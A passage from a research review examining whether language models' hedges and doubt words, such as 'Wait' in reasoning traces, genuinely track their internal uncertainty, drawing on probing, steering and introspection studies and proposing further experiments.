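| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 800 → 8,100 |

After training, Llama sounded far less certain on SuperGPQA, even though both measures of its internal confidence rose slightly. This may be because a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces learns to write "Wait" where DeepSeek-R1 wrote it, even if the smaller model is not uncertain at that point. The result is good evidence that training can add words of doubt as a style.

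The evidence is less clear for Qwen, whose DeepConf fell by about 0.09, although its decisiveness fell much more. The decisiveness ratings also exaggerate the change. One scored example in the judge's prompt is a pair of questions about whether someone is open to changing their view, rated 0.011. A step such as "What is the derivative here?" would probably also score low, even though it expresses no doubt, and reasoning traces contain many questions.

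Expressed doubt could also increase overall and still track confidence, if a model adds hedges everywhere but adds more at the steps where it is less confident. Comparing step-level correlations before and after training would show whether this happens, but Gani and colleagues report those correlations only as averages over models.

Prompting models to sense their own uncertainty had little effect on how much doubt they expressed. The researchers used a version of the *MetaFaith* prompt, which had raised the faithfulness scores of ordinary chatbots. On AIME, QwQ-32B's decisiveness went from 0.753 to 0.750. DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness rose only from 0.834 to 0.852, although its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 77.2%. The average change in faithfulness scores for reasoning traces was about zero.

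### Faithfulness scores for constant wording

DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on cMFG\*, the variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses. Gani and colleagues describe this as a moderate ability to match wording to confidence, but a model whose wording never changes can score just as well.

Suppose the average confidence of a model's traces ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, and within each trace half the steps lie 0.2 above the average and half 0.2 below. The model words every step at a decisiveness of 0.65. In a trace averaging 0.5, the steps have confidences of 0.7 and 0.3, so the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.2. The mean gap is the same in every other trace, which gives a cMFG\* of 0.80. If confidence didn't vary within traces, the same wording would score 0.925. A model that always sounded certain would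 score 0.65.

The study's highest scores illustrate the problem. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.914 on AIME with RCC and 0.900 with DeepConf. Its average decisiveness was 0.974, so it sounded certain nearly all the time, and its estimated confidence happened to be high too.

This also affects how to interpret the fall in scores after reasoning training. With RCC as the confidence measure, Llama's cMFG\* on SuperGPQA fell from 0.821 to 0.529, leaving a gap of about 0.47 between wording and confidence. Average decisiveness was 0.463 and average RCC was 0.888, a difference of 0.425, so nearly all of the gap comes from the model sounding less certain overall. The score can't show whether the model's words of doubt became less accurate markers of uncertain steps.

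Whether the models sounded too sure or too unsure also depends on how internal confidence is estimated. RCC exceeded decisiveness in 65% of examples and fell short of it in 27%, so by this measure the models sounded too unsure. The sampling estimate exceeded decisiveness in 46% of examples and fell short of it in 45%. The estimates have no natural common scale with decisiveness. Dividing DeepConf by 8, for example, was a choice based on its typical values, and a different divisor would have made the same traces look more or less faithful.

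### Doubt words as a predictor of wrong answers

A study that tests doubt words against the correctness of the final answer avoids these problems of scale. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, measure how much doubt a trace contains relative to how much checking:

HVR = h / (v + 1),

where h is the number of hedges, such as "maybe", and v is the number of phrases that announce a check, such as "let me verify". A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. With five checks, the ratio falls to 1. The researchers built a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of its traces, without using any information about which answers were correct.

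The study covered seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three sets of reasoning questions. The ratio separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.751, about as well as asking the model for a confidence score (0.745) or computing semantic entropy from ten samples (0.741). Combining the ratio with the requested score raised the AUROC to 0.790, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

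Traces without hedges, about a quarter of the total, led to the right answer 96.1% of the time. Accuracy over all traces was about 80%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. The researchers checked the 54 apparent errors in the hedge-free group by hand and attributed eight to the models and the rest to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. But they checked only the apparent errors, so the correction could only raise the group's accuracy.

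These results show that doubt words in reasoning traces help predict whether the answer is wrong. They don't show that the words depend on internal confidence, because a model could hedge more on questions that look hard. Length explains part of the effect, since harder questions usually need longer traces, but trace length alone had an AUROC of only 0.696. The ratio describes the whole trace, so it can indicate that the answer may be wrong without identifying the faulty step. This is compatible with the weak step-level correlations that Gani and colleagues found.

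The amount of hedging also varies between models. No hedges appeared in 53% of Claude's traces, compared with 0.9% of Gemini's. Both models' developers provide only summaries of the traces, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, readers can't compare two models' confidence by counting hedges.

### Doubt after the answer has settled

If words of doubt express low confidence in the coming answer, they should become rarer once the model has settled on one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. The researchers cut each trace off after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded the answer and its probability.

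Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. The boundary typically came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Google's Gemma 4, depending on the question set, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. From then on, the forced answer hardly changed.

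The researchers then counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. These words were about as common after the boundary as before it. None became consistently more or less common across all three models, and "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent both before and after it.

This is evidence against reading each "wait" as a sign that the model may change its answer, but weaker evidence that the model had no doubt left. The researchers counted a model as settled once its confidence passed the midpoint between its confidence without reasoning and its confidence with the full trace. If those values were 0.3 and 0.9, the model would count as settled just above 0.6, where some doubt would still be reasonable. In practice, however, confidence after the boundary was mostly close to its final level. The researchers also note that forcing an answer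 may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

Text after the boundary can still affect the answer. When the researchers changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer 72% of the time. Making the same changes before the boundary lowered these rates to 61% and 27%. A late check could therefore, in principle, catch a mistake even after the model has settled on an answer.

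### Doubt that prompts a check

Doubt words could be useful even if they are poor reports of confidence. Kim and colleagues argue that a model's internal assessment of its reasoning is "informationally inert" until the model writes it down, because each new token depends on the text so far. Once the model has written "Wait, is that correct?", it can respond to that question in later tokens.

The first part of this argument is too strong, because later tokens can also draw on the activations at earlier ones, as Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma's confidence scores. The written doubt adds no evidence about the problem, since the model produces it from text it already has, but the doubt can still change what the model does next.

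The researchers tested this with failed mathematics traces from two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They cut the traces off at points between 20% and 90% of their length, added a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right," and let the models continue. The models then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. Without the added phrase, recovery fell to nearly zero at the latest cut, so letting the models continue doesn't explain the benefit by itself. The phrase didn't identify a mistake, and it couldn't have reflected the model's confidence, because the researchers had written it.

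Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models began correcting themselves without any visible error in the trace, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% to 37.3% across four models. Whether this beats chance depends on how often the reasoning was wrong overall. If a quarter of all paths were wrong, doubts raised at random would be right about as often. But the researchers argue that for mistakes that cause no visible contradiction, a warning that is often false is better than no warning.

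They also trained models on 800 of their own correct traces, written under an instruction not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The comparison lacks models trained on 800 ordinary traces, so the training itself may have caused part of the loss. The result still suggests that doubt words help models answer correctly. Kim and colleagues call these words a "linguistic habit", which fits their evidence because a habit of checking every few steps would improve answers whether or not it tracked the model's confidence.

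### A shared direction for confidence scores and backtracking

An intervention on activations gives stronger evidence that internal confidence affects when a model voices doubt. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the points where three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models propose an answer in their traces. In about 87% of traces, the model considered only one answer, but it proposed an answer about eight times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one, compared with about 2% of final proposals.

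At each proposal, the researchers added text asking for a confidence score from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low scores from those for high scores to get a confidence direction, and computed a commitment direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. They steered the models along each direction and separately measured the changes in the confidence score and in the probability that the next word would express doubt. The table gives the difference between positive and negative steering.

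| Model | Direction | Probability of a doubt word | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction, which the researchers derived from requested scores, controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction had little effect on the scores. The scale's upper limit of 9 restricts how far positive steering can raise a high score, but the commitment direction also lowered scores far less than the confidence direction did. This may be because the commitment direction acts close to the choice of the next word. In Olmo, for instance, it directly promoted the marker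 that ends the trace.

Continued steering towards confidence, starting from an earlier proposal, shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens, while steering away from confidence lengthened it by 2,511. Accuracy changed little at the strengths the researchers selected. Steering also made rewritten proposals sound more or less certain, in line with its direction.

The confidence scores a model gives on request and the words of doubt it writes unprompted can therefore respond to the same internal state. This is hard to explain if the model has only learned to write "Wait" after an answer. But the state may be a readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is true, as Kumaran has argued about requested scores.

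Steering also can't show how much the models rely on this direction in ordinary reasoning. Without steering, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with a lower probability of a doubt word in all three models (correlations between −0.46 and −0.68). In Olmo and Qwen, but not in the DeepSeek model, they also predicted whether a proposal would be the last. Cheng and colleagues found traces in which the model settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. The doubt words stopped in those traces even though the model didn't sound confident.

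### Forecasts and the probability stated at the end

Many reasoning models also give a probability after the trace, which can be compared with a probe's prediction. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The model read a question, usually with several news articles, then reasoned and gave an answer with a probability. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the answer would prove correct.

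On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44%.

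If the stated probability carried no useful information, its AUROC would be close to 0.5. If much of the probe's information had been lost on the way to the output, the stated probability would rank the answers worse than the probe does. In this model, the main fault was in the scale, which a reader could learn to correct. The result therefore supports mild distortion over the absence of a signal. But equal AUROCs don't prove that the two measures share a source, since they could succeed on different questions.

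The probe also had an advantage in calibration because the researchers fitted it to known outcomes. In a separate mathematics test with a version of Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, they corrected stated confidence in a similar way, and its ECE was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

The stated probabilities of two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, left out more of the information the probes found. Neither model had special forecasting training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.783, against 0.669 and 0.691 for the stated probabilities. When the researchers removed traces that revealed the answer or a probability early, the probe's advantage remained clear in GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.110, but shrank to 0.055 in GLM-4.7-Flash and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The forecasting model's stated probabilities may have done so well because of its training.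 Its prompt also stated that its score would depend on the probability it gave.

The doubts in the trace seem to contribute little to that probability. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without any reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was almost the same as after a full trace, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. In the 8B model, a probe that used only the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. A forecaster's trace may therefore contain many expressions of doubt without much effect on the final probability, because most of the information behind that probability is available before the first doubt appears.

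## How to tell self-monitoring from stylistic hedging

Much of the evidence on hedges consists of correlations between a model's wording and some measure of its uncertainty. Such correlations can arise even if the model doesn't monitor its own uncertainty. For example, a model that has only learned to hedge about obscure people will seem to track its uncertainty, because its training data also contains less about them.

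To tell self-monitoring from a habit of hedging about obscure subjects, a researcher would have to change the model's uncertainty without changing the subject's obscurity. Suppose a developer taught the model every recorded fact about Ida Velling. The model would then stop writing "I think she studied in Copenhagen" if its hedges depended on its own uncertainty, but would keep writing it if it hedged because she is obscure. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for self-reports that are accurate because of a correlated cue rather than the state they describe.

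### Four criteria for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective.

Accuracy means the description is correct. The "I think" before "Copenhagen" is accurate if the model's confidence in that claim is lower than in the claims it states without hedging. Grounding means the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to, the description is accurate but not grounded.

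Internality means this influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. If a model gives two different birth years and then remarks that the date is uncertain, any reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the page. Metacognitive representation means the model registers something about its own state before describing it. In Lindsey's example, a researcher stimulates activations that favour the word "love" while asking a model what it is thinking about. The model may answer "love" only because that word has become likely. In the same way, uncertainty might directly raise the probability of "I think". Such a hedge could meet the other three criteria and be very useful to readers, but it would not show metacognitive representation.

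Lindsey tested Claude models by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. Another experiment is closer to spontaneous hedging because Lindsey did not ask the model to look for changes in its activations. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended, so its judgement depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

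### Locating a change in the activations

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that makes these criteria easier to check. The prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers either add a concept vector to the activations at one of the words or change nothing. The model must then give the label of that word, or answer "none" if they changed nothing. The researchers score only the first token of the answer.

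Qwen3-4B found the altered word in 54% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would find it in 10%. When nothing had changed, the models correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials, respectively. Some individual results were poor. With the digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama answered "none" for only 13% of the unaltered prompts, so it usually reported a change that had not happened.

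The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are parallel units in each layer that carry information between tokens. In each model, a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which word it named. When the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs for a change at one word and the router heads the outputs for a change at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. Setting the gate heads to their unaltered values made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried information about the change's location.

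Zou and colleagues judge accuracy by comparing the answer with the word they altered. To support grounding, they keep the text fixed while changing the activations. To support internality, they score the first token, before the model has written anything it could draw on. Their evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. Information about the location led to a report only when the gate heads also responded, which suggests that the change does not map directly to the answer. But a model might use two similar stages to identify which of ten words, if any, names a fruit, so a separate decision about whether to report does not by itself show that the model represents its own state.

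The task may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a similar task with nine sentences and trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even with the model's weights still random, before any training, the probe reached 37.2%. Later layers carry forward the trace of a large change almost automatically, so a model can learn to report that trace without any broader ability to inspect itself.

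Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as long as the activations they altered. Ordinary doubt about a birth year may leave a much weaker trace in the activations. Each answer in the study was also a single label, so the study shows that some reports can depend on internal changes, but it doesn't show that hedges in long text do.

### Privileged access

A hedge that meets the criteria may still give readers no information beyond what an outside observer could provide. People normally have privileged access to their own states. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, someone can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require a version of this access for introspection. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states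 more reliably than a third party could using a process that needs no more computation.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan defend a "lightweight" definition of introspection. It counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it reports. Song and colleagues object with the example of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used during the night, and correctly reports a fever. The reading links the report to the patient's temperature, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

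Their experiments concern a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote one sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or neither. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than other models did, and overall accuracy was no better than chance.

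The negative result is weak evidence about confidence. Temperature takes effect after the model has computed its token probabilities, so the activations at that step contain no record of it and the model can only infer it from the text. Activations do, however, contain information about whether a claim is likely to be right. The logic of the test still applies to hedges. If a second model of similar size could read the Velling biography and predict which claims the first model was uncertain about as well as the first model's hedges do, the hedges would not show privileged access. Obeso and colleagues found that probes work almost as well on another model's text, which suggests that an outside reader could infer a good deal about the first model's uncertainty.

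### Prompts that imitate a change in activations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would be reliable, and its report would have an internal cause. But it would detect size the way other programs detect colour or sentiment, without representing the activations as its own.

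In Lindsey's injection test, every trial was either ordinary or altered, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a condition they call "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but the researchers leave its activations alone. For example, the prompt might tell the model that it is obsessed with sushi. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should not report a change in this condition.

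When the only choices were an injected thought or no change, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B gave few false alarms on ordinary trials and detected a fair share of the injections, much as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a third choice, the models failed to distinguish it from injection. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly reported no change. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices but failed with three.

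Yes-or-no tests have another flaw. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that adding a vector made Llama-3.1-8B more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including factual questions whose answer is no. Asking the model where the vector was added avoids this problem.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. In one study, the label reflects how strongly a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, competes with a false claim in the prompt. A probe given only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the three possible labels at least as well as the models did. In one version of the task, the probe was 57% accurate using Gemma 3 27B's representations, while Gemma itself was 48% accurate. The models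 could therefore have succeeded by using information about the names, perhaps including how common they are.

In defense of introspection, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be its first stage, provided the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. They also found that random vectors of the same size almost never led to correct answers and caused no more reports than unaltered prompts did. If the models were detecting any large anomaly, the random vectors should have caused more reports. The comparison was uneven, though, because they had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best but did not select among the random vectors.

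Another reply is that the gaslight condition tests whether a model can identify the source of a state, not whether it can detect the state. A prompt about an obsession with sushi also changes the activations, so a model that reports an injected thought may have detected a real state but misidentified its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could fail to identify a state's source. They also couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used, and they conclude only that current evidence is insufficient.

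Confusion about the source of doubt matters less for hedges, because a hedge only has to convey how doubtful a claim is, not whether the doubt came from missing knowledge or from a suggestion in the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that models can detect that something has changed without reliably identifying what. Even this could support a useful hedge if the model attached it to the right claim. The probe that used only names raises a more serious concern, because a prompt for a biography also names its subject, and the name alone may predict much of the model's uncertainty.

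The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a behavioural measure from psychology that bears on second-order computation, the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well someone distinguishes the options in a task, and meta-d′, which is on a matching scale, measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio above 1 means confidence draws on information beyond the evidence behind the answer, as it could if it came from a separate evaluation. The measure usually needs a fixed set of answers, so it is hard to apply to a biography.

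### A functional meaning of "genuine"

Whether a model's hedges are genuine can be treated as a purely functional question about what causes them, separate from whether the model feels doubt. A fuel gauge connected to the odometer would be right on most trips, because fuel falls as distance rises. But if someone drained the tank, that gauge would not move, while one connected to the tank would fall.

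A hedge counts as genuine here if changing the model's uncertainty about a claim, while keeping the subject and the preceding text fixed, would change the hedge. This definition requires grounding and internality but leaves open whether the model represents its own uncertainty as such. That is harder to establish and matters less to a reader deciding what to check. The definition concerns function and makes no claim about experience, a limit that Lindsey also observes, as do Zou and colleagues.

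Hedging because a subject is obscure would not make a model very different from people. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people judge their memories partly by shallow cues such as familiarity, and some philosophers think that self-knowledge in general comes from inference. Someone who introduces a biography with "I've hardly heard of her, so I may be wrong" gives a useful warning about the biography as a whole but doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

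### Five tests for hedges in long text

The table lists the three views' predictions for five tests. On the self-evaluation view, hedges depend on a stored evaluation or a forecast of the claim's accuracy. The learned-style column describes the pure version of the learned-style view, in which hedges depend only on cues in the text.

| Test | Self-evaluation | Learned style | Distorted signal | Run so far |
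|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the requested tone but not the questions | The number of hedges changes, but the least certain claims still get them first | Hedges follow the tone, topic and position in the text | The order partly survives and is weaker in some tones | Requested scores and answers of up to about 250 tokens |
| Compare claims within one topic | Hedges fall on the less certain claims | Hedges follow position and type of fact | Hedges slightly favour uncertain claims, but a probe separates them much better | Apparently not on long factual answers |
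| Compare with another model's uncertainty | The model's own uncertainty predicts hedges better | Both predict hedges about equally well | The model's own has a small advantage | Probes and predictions on short questions, not hedges |
| Change the internal signal | The hedge on the affected claim changes | Hedges change only if the intervention also changes the tone | Hedges change too little or only after large interventions | Requested scores, one-sentence answers and reasoning traces |
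| Compare checkpoints before and after preference training | The link between hedges and the signal survives | Hedges move towards what raters like, with no link to the signal beyond shared cues | The link weakens although a probe still reads the signal | Requested scores and answers of up to about 250 tokens |

The self-evaluation and distortion views both predict that hedges depend on the model's internal uncertainty signal. They differ on how much of that signal the wording reflects, so the tests need a probe or repeated samples to estimate how much information was available.

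### Changing the tone and comparing claims within a topic

A test of tone works only if the internal signal stays the same while the tone changes. Zhang and colleagues, who found that praise and criticism raised the scores models gave when asked, also found that asking for a score had no significant effect on option probabilities in chatbots, though it slightly changed them in base models. Terranova and colleagues, in contrast, found that asking for a hedge made option probabilities less calibrated. Researchers therefore need to measure the signal under each tone.

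Existing prompts tend to mix tone with instructions to match the wording to the model's real confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tell the model in one prompt that it recently made an overconfident decision that led to a loss, and in another they permit filler words such as "uh" and "I guess". Both prompts also include the matching instructions, so any change could come from those or from the tone. A cleaner experiment would ask for the same biography in a confident and a cautious voice, with no other mention of uncertainty.

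Suppose the confident version of a biography hedges 2 of 30 claims and the cautious version hedges 10. If hedging reflects self-evaluation, the ten should include the original two, and all ten should be the claims the model is least certain about. A single biography is weak evidence, because ten claims chosen at random would include both of the original two about one time in ten. Hedging claims in a consistent order wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model that always hedges dates first would also do that.

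Comparing claims of the same type within one biography deals with that problem and also holds the subject's obscurity constant. The answers in UNCLE would allow this comparison, but the study would have to be large. At the hedge rates of about 1% to 6% that Yang and colleagues found for unknown facts, a biography of 30 such facts would contain 0.3 to 1.8 hedges on average, so collecting 200 hedges would take about 110 to 670 biographies.

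### Comparing a model with another model

If a model's hedges depend on its own uncertainty, its uncertainty should predict them better than another model's uncertainty does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) applied this reasoning to 21 open models. The paper measured how well each model's answers to questions about grammar and likely next words predicted its own token probabilities, beyond what a nearly identical model would predict. It concluded that the models fail to introspect about language.

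Applied to hedges, the comparison might give these invented results. Hedging correlates at 0.45 with the model's own uncertainty and at 0.42 with another model's, and the two uncertainties correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation measures the relationship between hedging (H) and the model's own uncertainty (U) after removing what the other model's uncertainty (V) can predict linearly:

r(H,U | V) = [r(H,U) − r(H,V) · r(U,V)] / √{[1 − r(H,V)²] · [1 − r(U,V)²]}

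= (0.45 − 0.42 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.8²)]

= 0.114 / 0.545 ≈ 0.21.

Adding the model's own uncertainty to the other model's raises the explained variance in hedging only slightly, from 17.6% to 21.3%. This increase corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.21. A researcher would need about 90 independent claims to distinguish that from zero, and more if the claims come from the same few biographies.

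This result would count against the idea that the two uncertainties are interchangeable as predictors, but it wouldn't prove that the model monitors itself. Suppose hedging depends only on obscurity, and that obscurity correlates at 0.486 with hedging, 0.926 with the model's own uncertainty and 0.864 with the other model's. If nothing else links them, multiplying these figures in pairs gives the three correlations in the example, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.8. The partial correlation is still 0.21, but only because the model's own uncertainty is a slightly better measure of obscurity. Including a direct measure of obscurity (such as how often each fact appears in the training text) or the uncertainty of several other models would help rule this out.

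A partial correlation near zero would be equally hard to interpret. Models that learned from similar text tend to be unsure of the same facts, so a model could monitor its uncertainty well and still show almost no advantage over another model. If the two models' uncertainties have a correlation of 0.8, only 36% of the variance in one is independent of the other, and errors from using few samples make up part of that 36%.

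In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's as it read the question. On full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally had no clear advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so predicting one model's success largely predicted the other's. To reduce this overlap, the researchers also compared the probes on questions that only one model answered correctly. There, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

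This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because, on these questions, any information in the other model's activations about its own success would mislead it. But this disadvantage could arise only if at least one model had information specific to itself, so the result still suggests that such information exists for facts. The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not examine hedges, so it leaves open whether this information affects a model's wording.

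Other studies disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were right. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict how their own behaviour would change did no better than other models trained on the same data. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour better than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies. Both positive results concern behaviour in general, while the studies of correctness, which is more closely related to uncertainty, found little or no advantage.

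*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and the models tended to fail when those responses were long. The paper suggests that a model may make such predictions by simulating its response internally, which may be impossible for a long response. A similar limit could affect an opening remark that some details may be wrong, because the model would have to predict many claims in advance. It would matter less for an "I think" just before the name of a single city.

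### Changing the internal signal

Interventions come closest to testing whether a hedge is genuine in the functional sense, but they have to change the model's uncertainty and not just its tone. Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations and changed the confidence scores that models gave when asked, and other experiments have steered hedges in single sentences and doubt words in reasoning traces. In most of these cases, the researchers derived the intervention from confident and doubtful outputs, so it could have changed the model's style instead of its uncertainty.

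*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), which has the same limitation, strengthened 20 features in Qwen3-4B associated with uncertain wording. Another model then rated the certainty of its answers about probable and improbable events. For probable events, the answers moved only from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger interventions had no further effect. For improbable events, the answers became steadily more uncertain as the intervention grew. This dependence on content would not obviously occur if the intervention simply made doubtful words more likely in every answer. But the model could also have learned that doubtful wording suits improbable events.

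A cleaner experiment would change what the model has learned. A researcher could train it on documents about invented people, all equally obscure, that agree on some dates and conflict on others. The documents would have to state every date flatly, so that the model couldn't copy hedges from them. Repeated samples would show whether the conflicts had made the model uncertain. If it then hedged the disputed dates but not the agreed ones in a new biography, obscurity couldn't explain the difference.

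Researchers could also look for components that hedging shares with other uses of uncertainty. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much each one cares about a washing machine's noise. They never trained it to describe those preferences. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

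They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character, and measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. In models with accurate descriptions, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate descriptions relied on some of the same parts of the added weights as the choices. However, all the accurate models started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints could have contributed to the gap in similarity.

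A similar study could compare the components that make a model hedge a claim with those that make it decline to answer a question about the same fact. Overlap would be evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could be a general tendency to be cautious rather than uncertainty.

### Comparing checkpoints

Preference training could weaken the link between hedges and uncertainty, but related evidence shows that it can also improve some self-reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether versions of OLMo-3.1-32B could detect injected concepts, scoring them by the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. After direct preference optimization, a version previously trained only on sample answers scored 14.4 percentage points in the best of three settings, but about zero with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. A similar experiment on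 Gemma 3 27B reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own chatbot version, so other parts of post-training may matter more for that model.

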